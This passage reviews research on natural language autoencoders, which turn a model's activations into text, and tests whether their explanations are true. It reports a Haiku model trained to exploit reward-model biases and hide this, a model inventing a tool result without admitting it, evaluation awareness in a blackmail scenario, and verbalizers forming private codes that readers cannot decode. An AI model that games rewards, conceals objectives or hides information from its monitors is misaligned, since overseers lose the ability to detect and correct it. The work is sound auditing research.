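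General claims were more reliable than specific ones. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), a news report, puts their reliability at about 64% for broad topics and 24% for details such as quotations and numbers. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, when explaining a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that reappeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that repeat across explanations.

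They also tested whether the reconstructor could help tell true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. A claim is grounded if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

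A false claim can still be grounded, as the wrong Korean chronicle was, because its name points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld argue that the whole pattern reflects closeness to the subject more than truth, and that true claims do best because they tend to be closest. Their argument is supported by the share of false claims, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. We would expect that share to fall if reconstruction strongly rewarded true claims over false ones.

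All these claims are about the text the target model was reading. Auditors most want to trust claims about the model's plans or beliefs, but nobody could check those in the same way.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

One can test a claim about a plan by altering the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit many times. The researchers then intervened:

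1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second. The difference, Δ, should represent the edit without the errors that both reconstructions share.
4. They added Δ to the target model's real activation at the line break, after scaling it to α times that activation's length, and let the model continue.

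When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

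The experiment shows that the text can be translated into a vector that changes what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a vector built from text about mice might promote the word "mouse" in any situation.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though its NLA explanations did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations and adding the resulting vector at one position made odd answers much more common, while a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no numbers, so the vector can't just have promoted a particular answer.

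Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that influences the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest, more cautiously, that the vector acts like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the answer without necessarily being a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

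An NLA also led to a discovery that didn't depend on editing vectors. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the training data.

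### Three ways to change evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning a test. The NLA's text for the same response included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because nobody can directly observe whether the model held that belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

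| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 evaluations against real use | Awareness above 5% on 10 evaluations, 4% on internal coding sessions |
| Steering the model towards or away from awareness, on six evaluations | Rose or fell as expected on all six |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic, on 11 evaluations | Equal or lower on all 11, with several differences within noise |

On seven of the ten evaluations with awareness above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports an NLA figure of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. The 4% for coding sessions represents two sessions out of 50, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

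These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one explanation in a thousand falsely mentioned a test, sampling 50 explanations per response would flag about 5% of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare conditions. The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the share of responses in which the model stated its suspicion, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely include the passage where it does so.

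The steering test is easier to pass than it looks. The researchers added a vector representing "being tested" to the activations at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can detect this vector, but not that the model comes to believe it is being tested without steering. The realistic prompts are a better test of that, since they change only what the model reads. But Šekrst and Geld point out that even with these prompts, the NLA might be detecting artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. A model could represent either without concluding that it was being tested.

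### The auditing contest

The most practical test was a contest in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden objective of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The model's training involved a fictional paper, attributed to Oxford, about reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor.

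Anthropic first trained the model on documents about this paper, then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. In an earlier account of the experiment, Anthropic explains that the only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's knowledge that reward models favour them. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, so its objective was evidently to score highly with reward models in general.

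In earlier contests, agents with an SAE could find the objective only if the SAE had been trained on data that included the fictional documents. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, notes the resulting criticism that the SAEs were mostly a search engine for incriminating data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text without those documents. Both read the same layer, just before the middle of the model.

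The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original contest. It could question the target model in every condition. The researchers varied whether it also had the NLA, the SAE and a tool for searching the target's training data. A run counted as a win if the final report established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just listing strange behaviours.

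| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of runs, against less than 3% without an NLA |
| All stages of training | Raised the win rate |
| Only the early stage, which contained the fictional documents | No benefit, because search alone worked well |

In a typical winning run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's explanations across the response. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. These explanations appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's turn.

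The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other behaviours. An SAE can express only the directions in its dictionary, and training on general text was unlikely to produce a direction for biases in reward models. The verbalizer could express the idea in ordinary words, even though nothing in the NLA's training text described the fictional paper.

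The verbalizer also had an advantage unrelated to the use of text as the latent code. It began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional paper. It might have extracted the idea of reward-model bias from the activation, or it might have extracted only "chocolate in a recipe" and filled in the rest from that knowledge. An auditor gets the right answer either way, because the target model has the same knowledge, but the result is not a clean comparison between a text description and a dictionary.

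Access to more data could make the agent perform worse. When it had only the early training texts, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional documents almost immediately, and the NLA was almost a distraction. When it had texts from every stage, it mostly searched the later stages, apparently because it expected the misbehaviour to come from there.

The layer also mattered. NLAs trained at the usual position, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a reward-model feature there, a hint that auditors of a new model would not have. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of strange behaviours that the agent found. They mainly helped it connect the behaviours, and even with NLAs, at least 85% of the runs without training data failed.

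### Expressiveness and simplicity

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see expressiveness as the main advantage of NLAs over SAEs. An explanation can combine familiar words to describe something that no dictionary entry covers. It can also include information that an activation stores nonlinearly, which an SAE's sum of directions may miss. Researchers don't have to study examples to name a feature, and they can try an intervention by changing a word. Other language models can search or summarise thousands of explanations.

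NLAs also don't require an auditor to start with a question. Before seeing the replies in Russian, an auditor would have had little reason to ask whether the model took an English speaker for a Russian. An unprompted mention of this is stronger evidence than an answer to that question, because the question suggests an answer.

An SAE has the advantage of being simple. A researcher can trace exactly which numbers in an activation made a feature active, and the SAE takes little enough compute to run on every token. A feature's label may be wrong, but the encoder has little capacity to add information that the activation doesn't contain. A verbalizer, by contrast, is a complete language model, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. If it identifies a maths problem from the activation, it could solve the problem while writing and output an answer that the target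 model had not yet reached.

Chalnev's experiments with arithmetic show that descriptions can also omit information that the activation contains. For sums with two-digit answers, a simple classifier could identify the first digit from the activation every time, but the digit appeared in only 52% of the descriptions. Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers at Anthropic, agrees that NLAs handle numbers poorly. A verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words at all. For example, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour might respond to the trigger without being able to describe it.

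Researchers can also use each method to check the other. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used SAE features to trace what had influenced the reply. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it affected the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool.

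## Tests of whether good reconstruction means a true explanation

Anthropic found that true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones on average, but the difference is too unreliable to show whether any single claim is true. In 2026, several outside researchers tested more directly whether good reconstruction means a true explanation. Most used the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. These models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

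### A warm start on false descriptions

During the warm start, the verbalizer learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. One group of researchers, whose results Denamganaï discusses, tested how much a finished NLA depends on those guesses. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code and varied only the descriptions Claude wrote.

In the mildest version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. The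 references probably declined because they used up some of the 150 tokens allowed per explanation without helping the reconstructor.

A false claim can be harder to remove, because it may still help the reconstructor. In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the NLA's claims against 1,000 new passages. The researchers call a claim that passed "plausible" instead of "true", because nobody knows what Qwen was computing.

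| | Usual descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false descriptions almost matched the ordinary NLA in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training on reconstruction made its claims slightly more plausible but made the ordinary NLA's claims much less plausible. The ordinary NLA evidently got most of its accuracy from Claude's descriptions, and reconstruction training reduced that accuracy.

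The researchers offer two hypotheses for why false text can produce such a good reconstruction. One is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true details. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, contributes far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA whose warm start used only that final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The other hypothesis is that the false claims vary systematically with the passage, and the reconstructor learns the pattern. If Claude tends to tell one kind of lie about recipes and another about contracts, the reconstructor can use the lie to identify the type of passage.

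Even the ordinary NLA in this experiment was poor. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA was right far more often, even about details, but it had a lower FVE, 0.61, so this comparison doesn't support using FVE as a measure of accuracy.

### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the explanations of the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Each test had three steps:

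1. The NLA explained an activation from ordinary web text and rebuilt it. The score was the cosine similarity between the original and the rebuilt activation, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the average for mismatched pairs.
2. A language model changed one specific claim in the explanation to a contrary one and left the rest alone.
3. The reconstructor read the edited text. Dingeto counted the claim as grounded if the score fell by more than a set threshold.

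Suppose an explanation mentions a rental contract for a flat in Lyon and scores 0.84. If changing "Lyon" to "Paris" lowers the score to 0.83, the claim about Lyon is not grounded at a threshold of 0.05.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at that threshold. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The result depends on the editor changing only the intended claim. Another language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The editor used for the final figures changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

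The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstructor can miss information that the activation contains. In one control, Dingeto added candidate topics to the explanations and ranked them by the resulting score. This succeeded only 28% of the time in recovering a topic known to be in the activation. Repetition could also hide grounding, because if an explanation mentions both Lyon and the Rhône, the reconstructor may still place the contract in Lyon after an edit to one of them.

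Dingeto then changed whole explanations to find out what supports the score:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The score therefore depends on the meaning of the text, but more on its gist than on its specific facts. This may be partly because specific facts are harder to recover from the activation. Simple classifiers recovered them with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist. The warm start taught the verbalizer to include details, so it tends to invent them when they can't be recovered from the activation.

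An ungrounded claim may still be true. For example, "Lyon" may be correct even if the reconstructor ignores it. But a high score isn't evidence for a claim that barely affects the score.

### Private codes in simple stories

Nobody knows exactly which facts an activation from web text contains. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on stories made from a template. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation taken after the object but before the activity. This activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the program that writes the stories chooses them at random.

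One explanation scored 0.94, although four of its five details were wrong:

| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The words "market", "mirror" and "paint" are false, but the reconstruction depends on them. The activity was not yet in the activation, so "paint" must have carried information about something else.

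Such codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with a similar template about a marketplace. For the details that carried a code, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points. The codes appeared even though training began with a warm start on correct descriptions.

Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims among the coded details fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, which would be unlikely if the new reconstructor were just worse. The overall score dropped by 0.17 to 0.38, which measures how much of the original success depended on the private code.

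The verbalizers also failed to report information that was available in the activation. In the marketplace stories, a simple classifier could read some details from the activation 55–72% of the time, but the explanations were correct about them only 15–26% of the time.

### A proof about swapped meanings

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent change in what words mean. The proof applies the earlier argument about invertible maps to text instead of numbers. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "French" and "Italian" wherever they appear. Suppose a new verbalizer applies σ to the old one's output, and a new reconstructor reverses σ before reading the text. The rebuilt activations are then the same as before, so any score that compares only the originals with the rebuilt versions, including the FVE, stays the same.

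A person who knows only ordinary English still reads "Italian" as Italian. If σ swaps each true claim with a plausible false one, they will prefer the false account, but the FVE won't change. If σ replaces every text with a random one, they will learn nothing from the texts.

The proof doesn't imply that training produces such codes, and Anthropic's penalty for departing from the initial verbalizer discourages them. Denamganaï also accepts that reconstruction and readability might rise together among the NLAs people actually train. The proof only rules out using the score as a guarantee.

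### Line-ups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï used a multiple-choice test to measure what a reader learns in practice. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a real conversation with a chatbot, such as its topic or what the user asked for. The reader then had to pick out this account from a group. In the easy tests, the other options were true accounts of different conversations. In the hard tests, they were copies of the correct account with one or two claims changed, such as a "reality-shifting adventure" becoming a "time-traveling" one.

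A reader might pick the right account just because the edited ones sound unnatural. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and measured the gain over that result:

gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) ÷ (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one. On near misses, a language model scored 0.615 when reading the NLA's explanations and 0.563 when reading the wrong ones. The gain of 0.052 is 12% of the 0.437 between the lower score and a perfect score of 1. The table gives the results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B.

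| Evidence and reader | Right conversation | Near misses | Near misses, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by a language model | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Explanation, read by a language model | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Explanation, compared using the reconstructor | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Activation, read by a simple classifier | 74% | 17% | 5% |

A reader of the explanation could usually tell which conversation it came from but could rarely reject a near miss. Results for Gemma-3-12B were somewhat better, with a gain of about 25% on near misses. The last column matters because the true account and its near misses share a lot of wording. After Denamganaï reworded the true account, only the language models still had a statistically significant gain.

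The transcript's result was perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only near misses that another model could reject after reading the transcript. The explanation describes only one activation near the end of the conversation, which may not contain every earlier detail. The classifier did no better when it read that activation directly, so the verbalizer is not the only cause of the low scores.

We also can't attribute all of them to reconstruction training. Denamganaï also tested an activation oracle, which learns from questions with known answers instead of from reconstruction. When simply asked to describe the text, the oracle gave the reader a gain of 19% on Gemma's near misses, compared with 26% for the NLA.

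### Did the model use the hint?

An auditor can read a transcript without an NLA, so Denamganaï's second test concerns whether a hint caused Qwen's answer, which the transcript doesn't show. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In some cases the hint caused Qwen to switch to the hinted answer, and in others Qwen would have given that answer anyway. Both kinds of transcript show a hint and a matching answer, so they can be told apart only by running the question separately without the hint.

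The activation just before the answer contained some of this information. A simple classifier scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of the 465 explanations from that position mentioned a hint, and no reader of the explanations gained more than 8%. Gemma's activations contained the information more clearly, with scores of 0.87 and 0.76, yet none of its 630 explanations mentioned a hint either.

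The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question, at the position where such classifiers worked best. The verbalizer had to select what to mention. Explanations from other positions might also have been more useful, although those from the end of the hint described it whether or not it later changed the answer. Still, an auditor would want to know that a hint had caused an answer, and the NLA's explanations omitted this even though the information was there.

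### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation without explaining what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to build the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if the new words change the rebuilt activation.

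They point to an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic as a better standard. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation predicted how changing the model would affect its answer, and that prediction could have been wrong. Reconstruction includes no such test. The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

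The steering experiments are the obvious reply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation and added the resulting vector to Opus 4.6, the model gave odd numbers much more often, so the word evidently did more than label an activation. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction. But they argue that the evidence about the model's choice came from steering it and watching what it did, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a false description that led to the same activation.

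This seems right about the score, but it makes the title of their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, too strong. The reward experiment is close to the test they ask for, since it checked a prediction derived from a claim about what a state does against the model's behaviour. They even propose using the same method more widely, by editing a claim about the model's processing, seeing whether the reconstruction changes and, if it does, steering the model with the difference. An explanation that passes such a test is supported by evidence, whatever its FVE.

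Adding a vector can create a state that the model didn't have before, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the original description was correct. Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour. Auditors most need explanations for production models that might be hiding an objective, but nobody has a known answer to compare those explanations with.

It is also unclear how often the second part of an explanation contributes as little to reconstruction as it does in their example. Anthropic's deletion test covered only claims about the text, so it doesn't show whether claims about a model's own processing help the reconstructor.

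### The same text with different secret words

A verbalizer might simply recover and summarise the text that the model has just read, instead of describing the model's state. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) call this objection text inversion and credit it to Jakkli and colleagues.

Many apparent successes could also occur if the verbalizer recovered the input text and drew its own inferences from it. Denamganaï describes WorkspaceBench, a benchmark that tests whether explanations contain the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the chemical symbol of element 26 must identify iron before it answers "Fe". NLA explanations often included such steps, though nearly all of them also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicts. But anyone who reads the question can work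 out "iron", so a verbalizer that recovers the question could too.

Torrielli and colleagues answered the objection with models that respond differently to the same text. They used copies of four open models that had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. For each model, the secret word was "moon" for one copy, "ship" for another and "snow" for a third. They gave all the copies prompts that contained none of these words, then used the original model's NLA to explain the copies' activations.

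At positions where the text was identical across the three copies, the explanations named the copy's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference. The verbalizer's own knowledge might explain Anthropic's success in the auditing contest, but it can't explain this result, because the verbalizer here began as a copy of the original model, which had never learned the secret. The information must have come from the activations.

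This is the clearest evidence that an NLA's explanations can contain something true about a model that isn't in the text. But it concerns a single word that training had made important to the model, and it doesn't show that the details of the explanations are correct. Torrielli and colleagues used one language model to judge most of their explanations, but that matters less here because anyone can check whether an explanation contains the word "moon".

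Blasi Núñez and colleagues made the comparison more direct by subtracting the original model's activation from the retrained copy's on the same input and having the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed most of the secret words they tested. It could work before the model had generated anything, because the most informative positions came before the user's message.

### Arithmetic with activations

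Describing a difference makes sense only if adding and subtracting activations changes the text in a corresponding way. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They recorded the activations for three of the words, calculated

king − man + woman

and gave the result to the verbalizer. If the text follows the arithmetic, it should mention a queen.

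They tried about 30,000 such combinations on each of four models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the explanations named the expected fourth word. The subtracted word almost never appeared, even though it was closely related to one of the added words. One added word appeared in 27–34% of explanations and the other in 45–78%.

Explanations that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, 91–95% of the time, which is evidence against the possibility that the verbalizer wrote "woman" and then produced "queen" by association. In analogies where the activation for the third word alone ("woman" in this example) had never led to the target, 77–82% of explanations of the combined activation still named it.

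These results are hard to reconcile with a complete scrambling of meanings like the one in Denamganaï's proof. If the verbalizer used "queen" to mean something unrelated, there would be no reason to expect the word where the arithmetic predicts it. Smaller distortions remain possible. The test also used single, common words, and the effect weakened at later positions. At one chat-format token after the word, none of the models' explanations mentioned any of the four words. An NLA that uses "queen" correctly may still invent the details of a long conversation.

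### Why the studies disagree about private codes

Dingeto found private codes in every standard run on template stories. Denamganaï looked for them in the released NLAs by swapping reconstructors between Qwen and Gemma. The reconstructor turns the explanation and each account in the line-up into activations, then picks the account whose activations are closest to the explanation's. If a verbalizer shares a private code with its own reconstructor, that reconstructor should do better on this test than the other model's.

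For Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor rejected near misses as well as Qwen's own did, with a difference of 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's. That advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and the paper doesn't explain why. Private codes therefore can't be the main reason both NLAs did badly on near misses.

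Rewriting the explanations gave similar results. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the rebuilt activation only 2% of the way towards that of a different conversation, measured by angle, while shuffling the words moved it 15%. Denamganaï concludes that any shared convention lies mostly in word order, but ordinary English also depends on word order, so the effect of shuffling is weak evidence of a code. More worryingly, 5% of the paraphrases moved the activation more than 25% of the way, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

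Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the systems tested. On the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto also attributes the high score to gist rather than codes. Codes can form much more easily in the template stories, where an explanation has to fill five slots from a short list of words, even when the activation contains nothing about some of them. A word in such a slot can be accurate only by luck, so training can make it stand for something else. An NLA that writes whole paragraphs can mention many true things instead.

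Size and training may also matter. Dingeto also trained an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the NLA reported from the passage, but only 6% of those words were true. This looks like the pattern in the stories, though false words can also help reconstruction by being close to the subject.

The tests also measure different things. Dingeto's test can find a single false word that affects the reconstruction. Denamganaï's test measures whether familiarity with a verbalizer helps in choosing between accounts, so it could miss a code that carries other information. Swapping reconstructors can also miss conventions that both NLAs share. Anthropic trained the Qwen and Gemma NLAs by the same method, and both may have picked up conventions from the descriptions used in their warm starts. Denamganaï cites further evidence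 from Audrey Anurin, who found that another model's reconstructor could use an NLA's explanations, but that this gave up the equivalent of 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

The same kind of swap could help explain the NLA that began with false descriptions. If its few true details carry the information, the reconstructor from the ordinary NLA should be able to use them too. If the information is instead in a regular pattern of false claims, that reconstructor should do much worse.

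## Changing what is trained when reconstruction is not enough

Training on reconstruction can make explanations both more informative and less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models with the standard recipe. As the FVE rose, the explanations contained more of the details that distinguish similar passages, such as who lent a book to whom. But the share of claims unsupported by the passage also rose, to 78–84% in the finished NLAs.

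Researchers have responded by changing how they train the verbalizer, by training the model that supplies the activations, or by giving up reconstruction as the objective.

### More activations and a late reward for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing kept the reconstruction objective but gave the verbalizer more input. Their standard NLA for Qwen3-8B takes one activation from layer 24, but some information is clearer at other layers. On six copies of Qwen trained to keep a secret word, this NLA found the word more reliably when given an early-layer activation, even though it had never trained on that layer.

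The improved NLA reads the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the chosen position, plus a learned summary of the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24 activation. After 500 ordinary training steps, there are 50 more with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each explanation with the passage and with four sampled continuations of it, and gives a score s from 1 to 9. The reward becomes

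reward = −(squared error) + β(s − 5) ÷ 4

where β is set so that accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in the reward.

Some of the tests concern facts that Qwen's activations may contain but that Qwen can't reliably state: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from the standard NLA's explanations than from the text itself. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a capable auditor might not need the NLA for these questions.

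Another test checks whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The researchers give Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They then ask the last question again without the mark to establish the hint's effect.

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from 28 layers | Finding secret words and injected concepts that are clear in early layers | Other tests stayed about the same or improved |
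| Summary of earlier positions | Dating books | Other tests stayed about the same |
| Late reward for true claims | Accuracy of claims about the text | Detection of injected concepts got worse |
| All three together | Most tests | Author's age and the effect of a hint |

Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalising false claims throughout training, but this made the explanations vague. One passage described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with the penalty wrote only "likely university setting". The penalised NLA made fewer false claims but gave the reader no more information.

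Penalizing false details can favor vague explanations. Suppose a true detail earns one point and a false one loses a point. If the verbalizer gets 24% of details right, as Anthropic's Opus NLA did, each detail loses 0.52 points on average, so leaving details out scores higher. Limiting the reward to the last 50 steps largely avoided the increase in vagueness. Opus's rating of the explanations' vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

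More input can also encourage copying. When the verbalizer was given 12 consecutive activations, its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-activation NLA, so copying can produce most of the reconstruction score.

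To reduce the work of reading long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing also averaged the activations over a window of text and explained the average. How well this works depends on how widely the information is spread. The secret word appeared mostly in explanations of activations from the start of Qwen's reply, so wider windows diluted it. In another test, after a tool failed, Qwen invented a result and didn't admit it. Signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond that passage.

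### Auditing scores that fall as reconstruction improves

Averaged over 12 runs, results on every test improved sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs got worse at dating books and at naming the technique Qwen had used on a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. An engineer who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

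Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might not appear in the explanations:

1. The activation may not contain it. This could explain why scores for the author's age and the effect of a hint stayed flat after the first 100 steps.
2. The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may not help reconstruction enough. As training continues, the verbalizer may replace it with something more useful to the reconstructor, which would explain the falling scores.
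3. Mentioning it may help reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. Scores for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of training.

The first reason is plausible for the author's age, which was harder to infer from text than a book's period, even for Opus. It is less convincing for hints. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations were no better than a transcript at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model. But in Denamganaï's tests, which used an older Qwen model and different hints, the activation did contain this information and the NLA left it out.

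### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues found that the standard reward also gives no credit for some information about the activation itself. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and left and right average to zero. The reconstructor's expected squared error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for writing "horizontal".

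An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. The reward depends on how well the reconstructor identifies the noise, summed over many noise levels. For example, if the noisy copy lies between right and up, the text "horizontal" rules out up and improves the reconstructor's estimate. The table compares the standard recipe with Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Unsupported claims | Writing faults per explanation | Correct answers about the passage |
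|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

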